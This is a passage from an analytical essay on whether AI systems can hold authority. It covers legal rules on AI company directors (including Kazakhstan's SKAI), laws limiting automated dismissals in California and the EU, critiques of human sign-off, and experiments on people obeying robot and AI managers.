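No Albanian law was written with a minister like Diella in mind. Company law is often clearer about who may hold office, because legislators had to decide long ago whether one company could be a director of another.

### Who may be a company director

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law requires every member of a board of directors to be a "natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. An AI system therefore can't be a director of a Delaware corporation, and if the shareholders voted for one, the seat would stay empty.

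The British rule is looser. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person, but the others may be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to require every director to be human, with exceptions, but governments did not bring that rule into force over the next decade. A program cannot be a director under the current rule because it is neither a human being nor a legal entity. But a company that sits on another's board could let software decide how it votes, as long as the board also had a human director.

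British law also recognises "shadow directors", people who hold no seat on the board but whose instructions it is accustomed to follow. An AI that a board habitually obeyed would otherwise fit this definition, but a shadow director must be a person. A court might instead ask whether a person was giving instructions through the AI and, if so, hold that person to a director's duties.

These rules cover directors only. They don't stop a company from calling a program its store manager, or from letting it run the store.

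### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's rule is as strict as Delaware's, yet the country's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has had an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) on its board since September 2025. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund announced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, which would draw on regulations and on the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that it would vote on strategic and financial matters.

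Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only individuals to be board members, according to the English translation on Adilet, the state's legal database. It also forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else. In its defence, the fund relied on a separate law that governs it, under which the government, its sole shareholder, elects the board.

In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the law firm Unicase, Ospanov (2025) doubts that this is enough. The fund's own law specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible, and Kazakhstan's general company law applies wherever the fund's law makes no other provision. If the power to elect included the power to ignore Article 54, the government could presumably also elect a company as a director, which the general company law does not allow.

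The financial regulator took the same view in a reply to an association of minority shareholders, which published the reply in January 2026. According to the Russian news agency TASS, the regulator wrote that the natural-person rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. It added that an independent director needs professional judgment and bears personal responsibility. The association also asked the prosecutor general to assess the appointment.

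Samruk-Kazyna's list of directors, *Board of Directors*, still included SKAI in August 2026. One reason may be that hardly anyone can sue. Ospanov explains that a shareholder can challenge a board decision that harms its interests, as can a director who voted against the decision or missed the meeting. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI, and the prime minister chairs the board. Albania's opposition deputies had a similar problem, because the institutions with the right to complain about Diella did not want to.

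### What SKAI's vote could decide

Each director has one vote, and a simple majority of those attending decides. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, in *Board of Directors and its Committees*, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election in 2025. The board had six human directors for most of that period. A seventh joined in December but missed all three of his meetings, so at most six humans voted alongside SKAI at any meeting.

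Suppose the six humans had split 3–3 over selling a stake in a mining company. If SKAI voted for the sale, it would pass 4–3. If a court later ruled that SKAI was never a director, the vote would return to a tie, and the sale would fail unless the fund's charter gave the chairman a casting vote. If all six humans had voted in favour, the sale would still pass 6–0 without SKAI's vote.

The votes seem to have been much more like the second case. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports a briefing by the fund's managing director for digitalisation. He said that SKAI gives an opinion on each of the three to seven items at a meeting and votes accordingly, and that it had voted for practically all of them, as had the other members. Its vote has therefore probably not decided anything. Its opinions might have persuaded a human director to vote differently, but an adviser without a seat could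 do that too. An Abu Dhabi holding company has given an AI system called Aiden Insight that role, as an observer on its board.

The fund does not treat SKAI quite like its other directors. Its annual report includes biographies of the seven human directors but not of SKAI, and does not list SKAI as a member of the audit or nomination committee. In December 2025 Samruk-Kazyna counted eight directors, four of them independent. The annual report names four human independent directors, so SKAI was apparently counted as the eighth director but not as an independent one, although Ospanov notes that the fund had told the stock exchange that SKAI was elected as an independent director. SKAI's independence would be hard to defend anyway, since the digitalisation director said that it runs on a model owned by a government ministry.

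The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot, and whether that person would be exercising a director's functions, which the law forbids anyone to transfer. He advises investors to seek written promises of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision that SKAI took part in. So far, the main legal effect of SKAI's vote may be that the fund's decisions are slightly riskier to rely on.

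### A company without members

In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software in the United States could get round the natural-person rules by acting through a company that has no human beings in it. The argument depends on the limited liability company (LLC), which needs no board of directors. Its owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

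Suppose a woman founds an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a particular program determines, and then withdraws. The company is still a legal person that can own property, sign leases and employ staff, but no human being is left to direct it. The program is not a legal person, but the agreement makes its outputs the company's decisions.

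Under American LLC statutes, a company generally dissolves if it has no members for a set period, which is 90 days in one widely used model law. But Bayern reads such provisions as defaults that an operating agreement can change. He also describes companies that own each other, so that each always has a member.

Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argued that legislators gave owners freedom to arrange their own affairs, and that courts would not stretch that freedom to let a company run forever without owners. A grace period exists to give, for example, a dead owner's heirs time to take over. Scherer seems more likely to be right about what a judge would do, at least if the company had harmed someone and nobody could be held responsible. Bayern's argument is stronger as a reading of the statutes' wording, and the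 mutual-ownership version is harder to dismiss because neither company is ever without a member.

If he is right, an employee of the memberless company would have nobody above the program to appeal to within the company, and no owner could withdraw what the founder had delegated. Luna's staff, by contrast, could appeal to the people at Andon Labs, and SKAI's seat depends on the government. The memberless company would still need a bank to pay wages and courts to enforce its contracts, and a legislature could close the gap by adding one sentence to the law.

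### California's law on dismissals

Most people never take instructions from a board of directors, but nearly every employee can be dismissed. Employees obey managers partly because they could lose their jobs, so a law that bars AI from dismissing people also limits how much authority an AI manager can have.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed such a law, Senate Bill 947, on 30 September 2026. Known as the No Robo Bosses Act, it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the output or other information such as personnel files and interviews. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate,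 incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

The dismissed employee must then receive a separate written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used.

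The statute's strongest part may be its burden of proof. If someone shows in a legal proceeding that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Without this, a worker would have to prove what a reviewer was thinking. But the statute does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over it. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed an earlier provision letting workers sue for damages themselves.

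Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* (2025). LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) shows that the veto stood. SB 7 contained much the same rule on dismissals. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and in most cases required employers to notify workers before using a system.

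The law that passed does not restrict an AI manager's everyday instructions. Luna could continue to set the rota and choose whom to hire in San Francisco without human review. If it recommended another dismissal after July 2027, Andon Labs would have to corroborate the recommendation. The company's staff did roughly that in August 2026, when the law did not require it.

### The European rules

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a job clearly qualifies. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even when an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the employee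 can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court applied this kind of test to Uber's closure of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and found the human involvement not much more than symbolic.

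The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA for her data and an explanation, but it described its scoring only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the bank decided whether to lend.

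The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the person could not get an explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, or from SCHUFA, which would not count as having decided anything.

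The SCHUFA case is nearly the reverse of *Pintarich*, the Australian case about the tax office's computer-generated letter. In SCHUFA, a number counted as a decision because of how other people used it, even though its producer called it mere preparation.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets a more specific rule for companies that organise work through an app or website. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the training and authority to override those systems' decisions, and the directive protects these overseers from dismissal for doing so. A worker can also demand a review and must receive a reasoned written answer within two weeks. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. In a country that misses the deadline,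 platform workers will still depend mainly on the GDPR.

The EU's AI Act covers employment more widely. It classes systems as high-risk if they are used to promote, dismiss or monitor workers, or to allocate tasks to them. Their makers must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them, and employers must assign a competent person to oversee them. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

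### A hundred dismissals in an hour

Suppose an AI system at a delivery company recommends dismissing 100 workers for poor performance. A manager approves every recommendation in an hour, spending an average of 36 seconds on each person.

Her employer in California would argue that it did not rely solely on the AI, because she approved each case. That argument might succeed, but the employer certainly relied primarily on the AI, so she had to corroborate the output. She can't have read a personnel file or interviewed anyone in 36 seconds, but she could have looked at figures showing that a driver was late for 17 shifts. The statute lets her use the same data that the AI used and sets no minimum review time. If she only clicked to approve, the company has broken the law, and its 100 notices stating that a human corroborated the output are false. At one violation per dismissal, the penalty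 would be 100 × $500 = $50,000, which may be less than proper reviews would have cost, though a court could also award attorney's fees and other relief.

Under the GDPR, the manager's hour looks like the token gesture that the guidelines describe. A court would ask whether she had the power to reject a recommendation, whether she ever did, and what information she saw. If her part was only symbolic, the AI made the decisions, and the company needs one of the exceptions. Consent is a weak exception in employment, because someone who fears for their job can't easily refuse it. If an outside firm produced the scores, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the firm may have made 100 automated decisions, even if the manager's part was not a complete formality.

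The Platform Work Directive requires a human to "take" the decision, and the company would point to her name on all 100 decisions. A national court would have to decide whether that is enough. Unlike Californians, each worker could demand a reasoned review within two weeks, which would require someone to spend more than 36 seconds on the case.

The AI Act's duties would apply from December 2027, but they do not depend on whether the manager herself decided whom to dismiss. A company could satisfy them by buying a system with a working override and giving it to a trained manager, even if she never used the override. The company would be in a weaker legal position if it had told her to finish the list of dismissals in an hour, because she would have had the power to object but not the time to find a reason.

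So the same hour of clicking might count as a human decision in one court and an automated one in another.

### Whether sign-off keeps a human in charge

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the California bill, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", according to MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Requiring human sign-off partly achieves this, because a person must sign each dismissal, can refuse to, and may have to explain the decision in court. A worker who has been told "the system decided" also has a person with whom to dispute the decision.

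Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, thinks people cannot do what such rules expect of them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares what 41 policies expected of human overseers with experimental research on how people use algorithmic advice. People were poor at judging when an algorithm was wrong, and often overrode it when it was right. Green concluded that oversight rules give a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt a bad system, and shift blame from those who chose the system to the person who failed to correct it.

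Newer experiments mostly support his doubts about people's ability. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too in up to 90 per cent of cases. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But the combination improved results where the humans were better at the task than the AI.

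That exception fits some evidence from real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where faulty software had shown staff some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family and were used to judging such calls. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found in Dutch experiments that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice.

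Reviewers can evidently correct an AI if they know the work, have information of their own and have time to use it. The manager with 100 names did not have that time. Green proposes that an organisation should have to show beforehand that its form of oversight works. The California law requires a human to corroborate a dismissal, but it does not require any evidence that the human would notice a mistake.

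Part of the case for sign-off survives this objection, because a person can be answerable for a decision without making it well. If the manager approves every dismissal without reading it, a court can still question her, but in practice the AI holds the power to dismiss.

An approval rate of 100 per cent doesn't prove that this has happened, since the AI may have been right every time. A company could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the list and withdrawing them before any letters go out. Airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. If a reviewer would catch half of such errors, the chance that she misses five out of five is

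0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03.

A manager who approved all five would almost certainly be catching fewer than half, and the company could give her more time, better information or a shorter list.

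## Experiments in which people take orders from a machine

Laws can require that a company's directors be human or that a human decide on dismissals, but most instructions at work involve neither. To test whether people follow such instructions from a machine, researchers can put a person and a machine in the same role, have both give the same orders, and compare how many people obey each. Andon Market could not provide this comparison because no human manager ran an identical shop.

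### A tedious task and a robot called Jim

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment at the University of Manitoba in Canada in which people renamed computer files by hand, changing the ending of each name from "jpg" to "png". The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and participants did not know how many batches there were. Some took instructions from a person in a lab coat, and others from Jim, a small, child-like humanoid robot that sat on a desk. Whenever a participant tried to stop, the person or the robot urged them to continue. The session ended after 80 minutes, or sooner if the participant had objected five times.

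According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86 per cent of participants obeyed the human and 46 per cent obeyed the robot. The researchers had told participants twice that they could quit whenever they liked.

The model of disobedience would not have predicted even the lower figure. Jim's participants had no job to lose, so *s*<sub>A</sub>, the cost of dismissal, was zero. The model's condition for obeying an unwelcome order then becomes

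δ*b* ≥ *b*,

which is false for anyone who gains by stopping (*b* > 0), because δ is less than 1. Something other than fear of dismissal must have kept them renaming files. Stanley Milgram, the American psychologist whose obedience experiments of the 1960s inspired this one, noticed that his participants dreaded seeming rude if they broke off to the experimenter's face. It is presumably less embarrassing to defy a small robot, which would explain part of the gap between Jim and the human. Some participants may also have felt that they had promised to help with the research.

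The authority may not have been Jim's. An operator in the next room secretly controlled the robot, and the researchers told participants they were helping the engineering department test its artificial intelligence. The researchers later suggested that people may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something unusual, or may treat a person as the real authority behind it. A participant who kept going because the university seemed to want the data was obeying the university. Similarly, an employee who follows a program's instruction because it comes from the employer is obeying the employer.

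Besides being a machine, Jim was tiny, gave less varied answers than the human, and paused to "think" while a light blinked on its chest, which gave the operator time to respond. The 40-point gap is therefore between one particular robot and a person in a lab coat, and people might have obeyed a more imposing machine more often.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, followed this up by varying the robot's body and whether it seemed to act on its own or by remote control, and found no effect of either. Obedience was 38 per cent for a disc-shaped robot and 50 per cent for a machine that looked like a computer server, compared with Jim's 46 per cent. Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, but half of the server's participants continued even though it had no face or arms. Geiskkovitch and colleagues thought that obedience might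 depend more on how much authority people believed the robot had.

If they are right, an organisation could raise a machine's authority by presenting it differently, without improving it. In *Can robots be managers, too?*, Young and Cormier (2014) concluded from the early results that robots might eventually take on some of a manager's simpler tasks. They were writing long before anyone could converse fluently with a language model, and people may respond differently now that many of them do so every day.

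In 2025 Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland published a version of the task in which Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, took the experimenter's place. Sixty-three per cent of participants obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed the human. The gap was much narrower than in Manitoba, perhaps because people had become used to talking machines, or because Pepper is harder to dismiss as a toy. The experiments used different robots in different countries, so comparing them can't establish which explanation is right.

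Participants under the robot also did less work. They renamed an average of 224 files, 37 per cent fewer than the 355 renamed under the human. The average time per file was 82 seconds under the robot and 23 under the human, although a few people who almost stopped working could account for much of that difference. Counting only the people who walked out would overestimate the robot's authority, because workers can stay and withhold effort.

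### Orders to hurt someone

In Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor, but the volunteers did not know this. Many went to the top of the scale, 450 volts.

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports a milder version of Milgram's procedure, in which 20 people took orders from a professor and 20 from a robot. Participants were told to press ten buttons, one after another, because such research may now go only as far as an apparent 150 volts, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. In each group, 18 people (90 per cent) pressed all ten. Two people refused under the professor, at the seventh and ninth buttons, and two refused under the robot,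 both at the eighth.

Equal results in groups of 20 don't prove that the robot had as much authority as the professor. If only 75 per cent of people would obey the robot to the end, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of at least 18 out of 20 doing so. Nearly everyone obeyed each of them, so the professor had little room to do better than the robot. The experiment also stopped at 150 volts, so it could not show whether people would have broken off sooner with the robot than with the professor at higher voltages, where more of them might have wanted to stop.

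Lanz, Briker and Gerpott compared human and AI supervisors who gave employees unethical instructions. Researchers had reasons to expect either supervisor to be followed more, because many people dislike taking direction from algorithms, but many also consider algorithms fast and unbiased and prefer their advice. Across four experiments with 1,701 participants, employees consistently followed unethical instructions more when they came from a human. These experiments are stronger evidence about whether people obey a human more than a machine than the Polish study of 40 people, because they had many more participants and got the same result repeatedly. But the orders were different, and people may not react to an instruction to bend a rule at work as they would to an instruction to press a button in a laboratory.

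### Why the machine sometimes does as well

The electric shocks produced no gap between obedience to the robot and obedience to the human, although they should have produced the largest gap if people obeyed machines less when an order was more harmful. The way the harm builds up may matter more. Each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before, so someone who had pressed the sixth button had no obvious reason to stop at the seventh. Pressing the ten buttons also took much less time than the 80 minutes of renaming files, during which a bored participant could reconsider hundreds of times. If a robot exerts less social pressure than a person, that difference has more time to affect obedience in the tedious task.

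Participants may also have had different ideas about who had authorized the machine's orders. Someone in a university laboratory can reasonably suppose that the researchers would not let anybody get hurt. To that person, an order to continue implies the university's assurance that continuing is safe, and it matters little whether a robot or a person gives it. The Manitoba researchers presented their robot as a prototype on trial, so a participant could easily think it had made a mistake. An employee who receives an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor can't be sure that the company intended the instruction, and may expect to be blamed if it didn't. This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments varied who had authorized the orders while keeping everything else the same.

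People can also follow a machine because they think it knows something they don't, whether or not it has an official title. Science in Poland mentions research on evacuating burning buildings, in which most people followed a robot even when it headed for a dark room with no visible exit. They probably thought it knew the way out, and they might have trusted a sign on the wall for the same reason.

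No one in these experiments risked losing a job by refusing. Employees might, and they would lose the same wages whether a person or a program gave the order. In the model, a larger *s*<sub>A</sub> would make both supervisors' orders harder to refuse, so the gap between them would probably shrink, and an employer who can dismiss people may not notice it. The laboratory results are therefore best read as estimates of how much compliance the role produces without a threat behind it. Under those conditions, a machine gets a good deal of compliance with unwelcome orders, though usually less than a person does.

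### Lower pay under an AI manager

Most instructions at work are neither cruel nor pointless, and workers are more likely to resent how a manager judges them. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside Minecraft, a computer game in which players mine materials and make things from them. They hired 382 players to craft an iron pickaxe. Each player had three ten-minute attempts while a manager's avatar watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

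Some of the managers were people who had done especially well in a training round. One of the AI managers was a working program, though not a language model, that applied rules designed by humans, based on how quickly the player completed the steps towards a pickaxe. It could not talk to the players, so the researchers turned off communication for the human managers too, to keep the comparison fair.

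The human managers rated 32 per cent of attempts as intermediate and 46 per cent as advanced, so a player earned on average

0.32 × 20 + 0.46 × 50 ≈ 29 cents per attempt.

The AI manager rated 88 per cent as intermediate and only 1 per cent as advanced, which comes to

0.88 × 20 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 18 cents.

That is about 40 per cent less. But Dong and colleagues detected no drop in how fair the players thought their evaluations were, or in how motivated they said they felt before the next attempt.

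Dong and colleagues' explanation is that players judge an unfavourable rating differently when a program gives it. Under a human manager, players who were rated lower than they had rated themselves thought the rating much less fair than players who got what they expected. Under the rule-based AI, this difference was smaller. Players who thought their rating fair were more motivated in the next round whoever the manager was, so the AI could pay less without the usual loss of motivation. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less disrespect in a program's judgment because they don't think it intends anything. In another group, where human managers received the AI's recommendation before giving their own rating, players' sense of fairness again depended on whether the rating matched their expectations, which supports this explanation.

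However, nobody in the experiment saw their pay fall by 40 per cent. The figure compares two groups of players, and those under the AI did not know what the human managers were paying. Before they began, 61 per cent of players had rated themselves as intermediate, and the AI mostly agreed. If everyone had received their own rating, the average would have been

0.61 × 20 + 0.31 × 50 ≈ 28 cents.

The difference between 28 and 18 cents comes largely from the 31 per cent of players who thought they were advanced, a rating the AI almost never gave. These players had the most reason to object, but they could not compare their pay with that of colleagues or with what a previous manager had paid, as workers in a real workplace would.

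A second AI manager, trained on crowdworkers' assessments of recorded games, was harsher still. It paid an average of 11 cents, about 60 per cent less than the human managers. Players under this manager did consider their evaluations less fair, and their motivation fell. It may have been too harsh, or its way of judging may have seemed arbitrary. However, the estimated effect on motivation was −0.14 for this manager and −0.07 for the rule-based one, with widely overlapping margins of error. The rule-based manager may therefore also have reduced motivation, but by too little to detect among its 98 players.

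Despite these doubts, the result matters for authority, because a low rating is nearer the edge of the zone of acceptance than an instruction to mine iron. If workers resent low ratings less when they come from a program, an employer could use the program to do things that a human manager would hesitate to do in person. Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation". Their players were mostly men, with an average age of 26, and any dissatisfaction had about 40 minutes to develop.

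In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) put 556 Americans in teams of three to solve a picture puzzle online. A manager, presented as either a human or an AI, then named the best player, who won an extra £0.50, but the choice was actually random. Winners rated their manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy, and losers rated theirs lower, whether the manager was presented as a human or an AI. Losers judged AI managers with a female identity especially harshly.

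Cui and Yasseri's managers had a picture and often a gender, whereas the rule-based program in Minecraft was much less personal. People may more readily feel insulted by a manager that resembles a person. If so, Andon Labs and the Albanian government may have made people more likely to take offence at Luna's and Diella's decisions by giving the systems women's names. An employer who wanted staff to accept unwelcome decisions quietly might do better with an impersonal name, such as "the scheduling software".

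### Reminders and what people say about AI bosses

The American company Inspira and academics from three American universities tested Inspira's AI manager at Student Marketing Agency in Vancouver. The agency's employees were students who worked remotely at flexible hours. The AI helped them plan their workloads, checked their timekeeping and sent them reminders. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* reports that the trial involved the agency's senior manager, Hannu Rauma, and 26 of his 83 employees. One group had a human manager, another had the AI, and a third had both.

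| | Human | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned the workday in advance | 45% | 44% | 72% |
| Logged in on time | 44% | 42% | 46% |

The AI manager did about as well as the human manager, but neither did well. Employees with only an AI manager or only a human manager usually did not plan their day or log in on time.

The jump to 72 per cent might mean that people take an AI more seriously when a human manager supports it. It might also mean only that two managers remind people more often than one. Suppose the human and the AI each succeed independently, at the rates they achieved alone. The chance that at least one of them gets an employee to plan the day is

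1 − (0.55 × 0.56) ≈ 0.69,

which is close to 72 per cent. But the same calculation for logging in on time gives 1 − (0.56 × 0.58) ≈ 0.68, far above the actual 46 per cent. An extra reminder may help someone who has forgotten to make a plan and do nothing for someone who is still asleep. With 26 employees in three groups, a few unusually organised students could also have produced the whole difference, and Inspira had a commercial interest in the result.

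Mengchen Dong, who led the Minecraft study, had earlier worked with two colleagues on an experiment with workers who do small paid jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers under an AI manager did not differ significantly from those under a human in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to continue. In a survey for the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

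These results are compatible, because people can dislike an arrangement and still do the work. People who take small jobs online often never meet the person who assigns them, so replacing that person with an AI changes little for them. The disapproval might matter more in jobs where workers expect a manager to help with their career or a family emergency. Survey respondents are also answering about AI managers in general, and may be thinking of the power to dismiss people, which the AI in the experiment did not have.

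Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also describe five studies of how it feels to be managed by an algorithm. Some participants received live instructions and feedback from a manager based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. People felt they had lower status under an algorithm, apparently because they took being managed by one as a sign that their work was simple. They also reported more negative emotions. This gives people a reason to resent their employer for appointing an AI manager, even if it manages well.

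A current language model could answer each objection with a good argument, which GPT-3 would have done badly and Jim's operator mostly did not try. If a participant kept renaming files because the model had convinced her that the data would help medical research, she would be acting on persuasion. An experiment on authority would have to distinguish her from participants who continued because the model was in charge. It could have the model only repeat the order to one group and argue for it to another, then compare how many people in each group continued.

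### Distrust among delivery riders

Mingyu Li and Bradford Bitterly, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, surveyed 400 food-delivery riders in the Chinese cities of Shenzhen and Linyi who could be penalised for refusing instructions. For half of them, an AI system assigned deliveries, punished delays with fines or suspensions, and dismissed riders, all without human involvement. The other half used the same system but also had human managers, who held daily meetings, corrected unfair assignments and helped riders contest penalties.

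Workers trusted AI managers much less than human ones. But the riders' human managers did useful things that the AI didn't, so that comparison alone could not show whether people distrust AI as such. Li and Bitterly therefore asked 400 American employees to imagine delivering food under either an AI system or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring. Participants still trusted the AI less. Further studies suggested that people trusted it less because they did not believe it cared about them, and that this made little difference in routine matters such as an ordinary request for time off.

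The riders managed only by the AI distrusted it, but they were still delivering food for it when Li and Bitterly surveyed them. The survey would have missed riders who had quit in disgust or lost their accounts for repeatedly refusing the AI's orders, so it can't show how many there were. It does show that people can work under an AI manager they don't trust, just as the barista who mocks Mona's purchases still makes the coffee.

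### When following the system becomes normal

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system at work for at least three months. Only five worked under what the researchers call a managerial AI, meaning a system whose output was the expected course of action. The five were two crew members at chain businesses, a supply-chain analyst, a recruiting director and a marketing manager.

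According to Lee and colleagues, following the system became the default and departing from it became harder. The recruiting director's AI only made recommendations, and he could in principle reject any of them, but he then had to explain himself to his team. He said "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Nobody asked him to defend a choice that agreed with the AI. Robodebt placed a similar burden on welfare recipients, who had to disprove the program's figure, but the director faced no penalty beyond an awkward conversation. That was evidently enough that he usually went along with the AI unless someone had a very strong reason not to.

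An experienced recruiter could still win that argument occasionally, but it was harder for a crew member to dispute a pattern. One crew member noticed that the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar and wondered whether this was because the colleague was faster, but he had no way to find out. He also missed talking to managers and other workers, whom people could previously ask about such things.

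Some people ignored these systems. The supply-chain analyst complained about colleagues whose attitude was "I'm gonna ignore it and do my own thing", and said that this disrupted everyone else's work. Lee and colleagues observe that managers could see how one person's deviation affected the rest, while workers mostly saw only their own tasks. Some of those colleagues might have complied if anyone had shown them the consequences, but then they would have been complying partly because of the explanation, not just because of the system's authority.

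Wikipedia's volunteers could not ignore ClueBot, a program that deletes edits it classifies as vandalism, because it acted without their cooperation. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study, published in January 2026, of the debates among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders when the program was up for approval in 2010. ClueBot was then catching about 70 per cent of vandalism, but contributors objected to software that could overrule them. They appealed to the committee that decided what the program could do, and the committee went to the developers. The developers refined ClueBot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions.

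ClueBot stayed in use, and its error rate fell. It kept a narrower authority after the challenge because people with power over it were willing to change it. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, said that contributors could not get the bot to change but could go to the committee. Riders whose app has no human managers need the money, unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, and have nobody similar to go to.

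### How long people keep obeying

Standing obedience requires people to keep following instructions from week to week, but most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and a half. Milgram's procedure and the file-renaming task also repeat essentially one order, whereas a new rota each week gives people a fresh chance to refuse. Someone who obeys "please continue" for 80 minutes may find it hard to stop once she has started, but that might not bring her back on Monday to rename more files.

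In each case, a human institution also backed the machine. A university introduced Jim and the shock-giving robot, and researchers paid the Minecraft players whatever the program awarded. At the marketing agency, Rauma was still the students' boss. None of these studies tested what the machine could achieve without the institution. That would hardly be possible in a laboratory, because participants know somebody organised the experiment even if nobody is in the room.

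A company with many branches could come closer by giving every branch the same AI scheduling system and telling the staff in half of them, truthfully, that nobody would check whether they followed it. If staff in those branches still followed the system six months later, they would be doing so from habit or because they thought it reasonable, not because they feared an inspection. The company would also need some branches with human schedulers for comparison, since staff also ignore human managers who never check on them.

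The crew member who wondered about the bar described something similar to what happened at the unchecked branches, though without a comparison group. Someone visited his workplace to check whether staff were following the scheduling system and nagged them if they weren't. "Then we follow it for a while," he told Lee and colleagues. He said they eventually went back to doing what they wanted because they didn't really like it.

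## Whether an AI's authority could be justified as well as accepted

The crew member and his colleagues gradually stopped using their scheduling system because they didn't like it, but they may still have had good reason to follow it. Robodebt was the reverse, since many people paid although nothing justified the demand.

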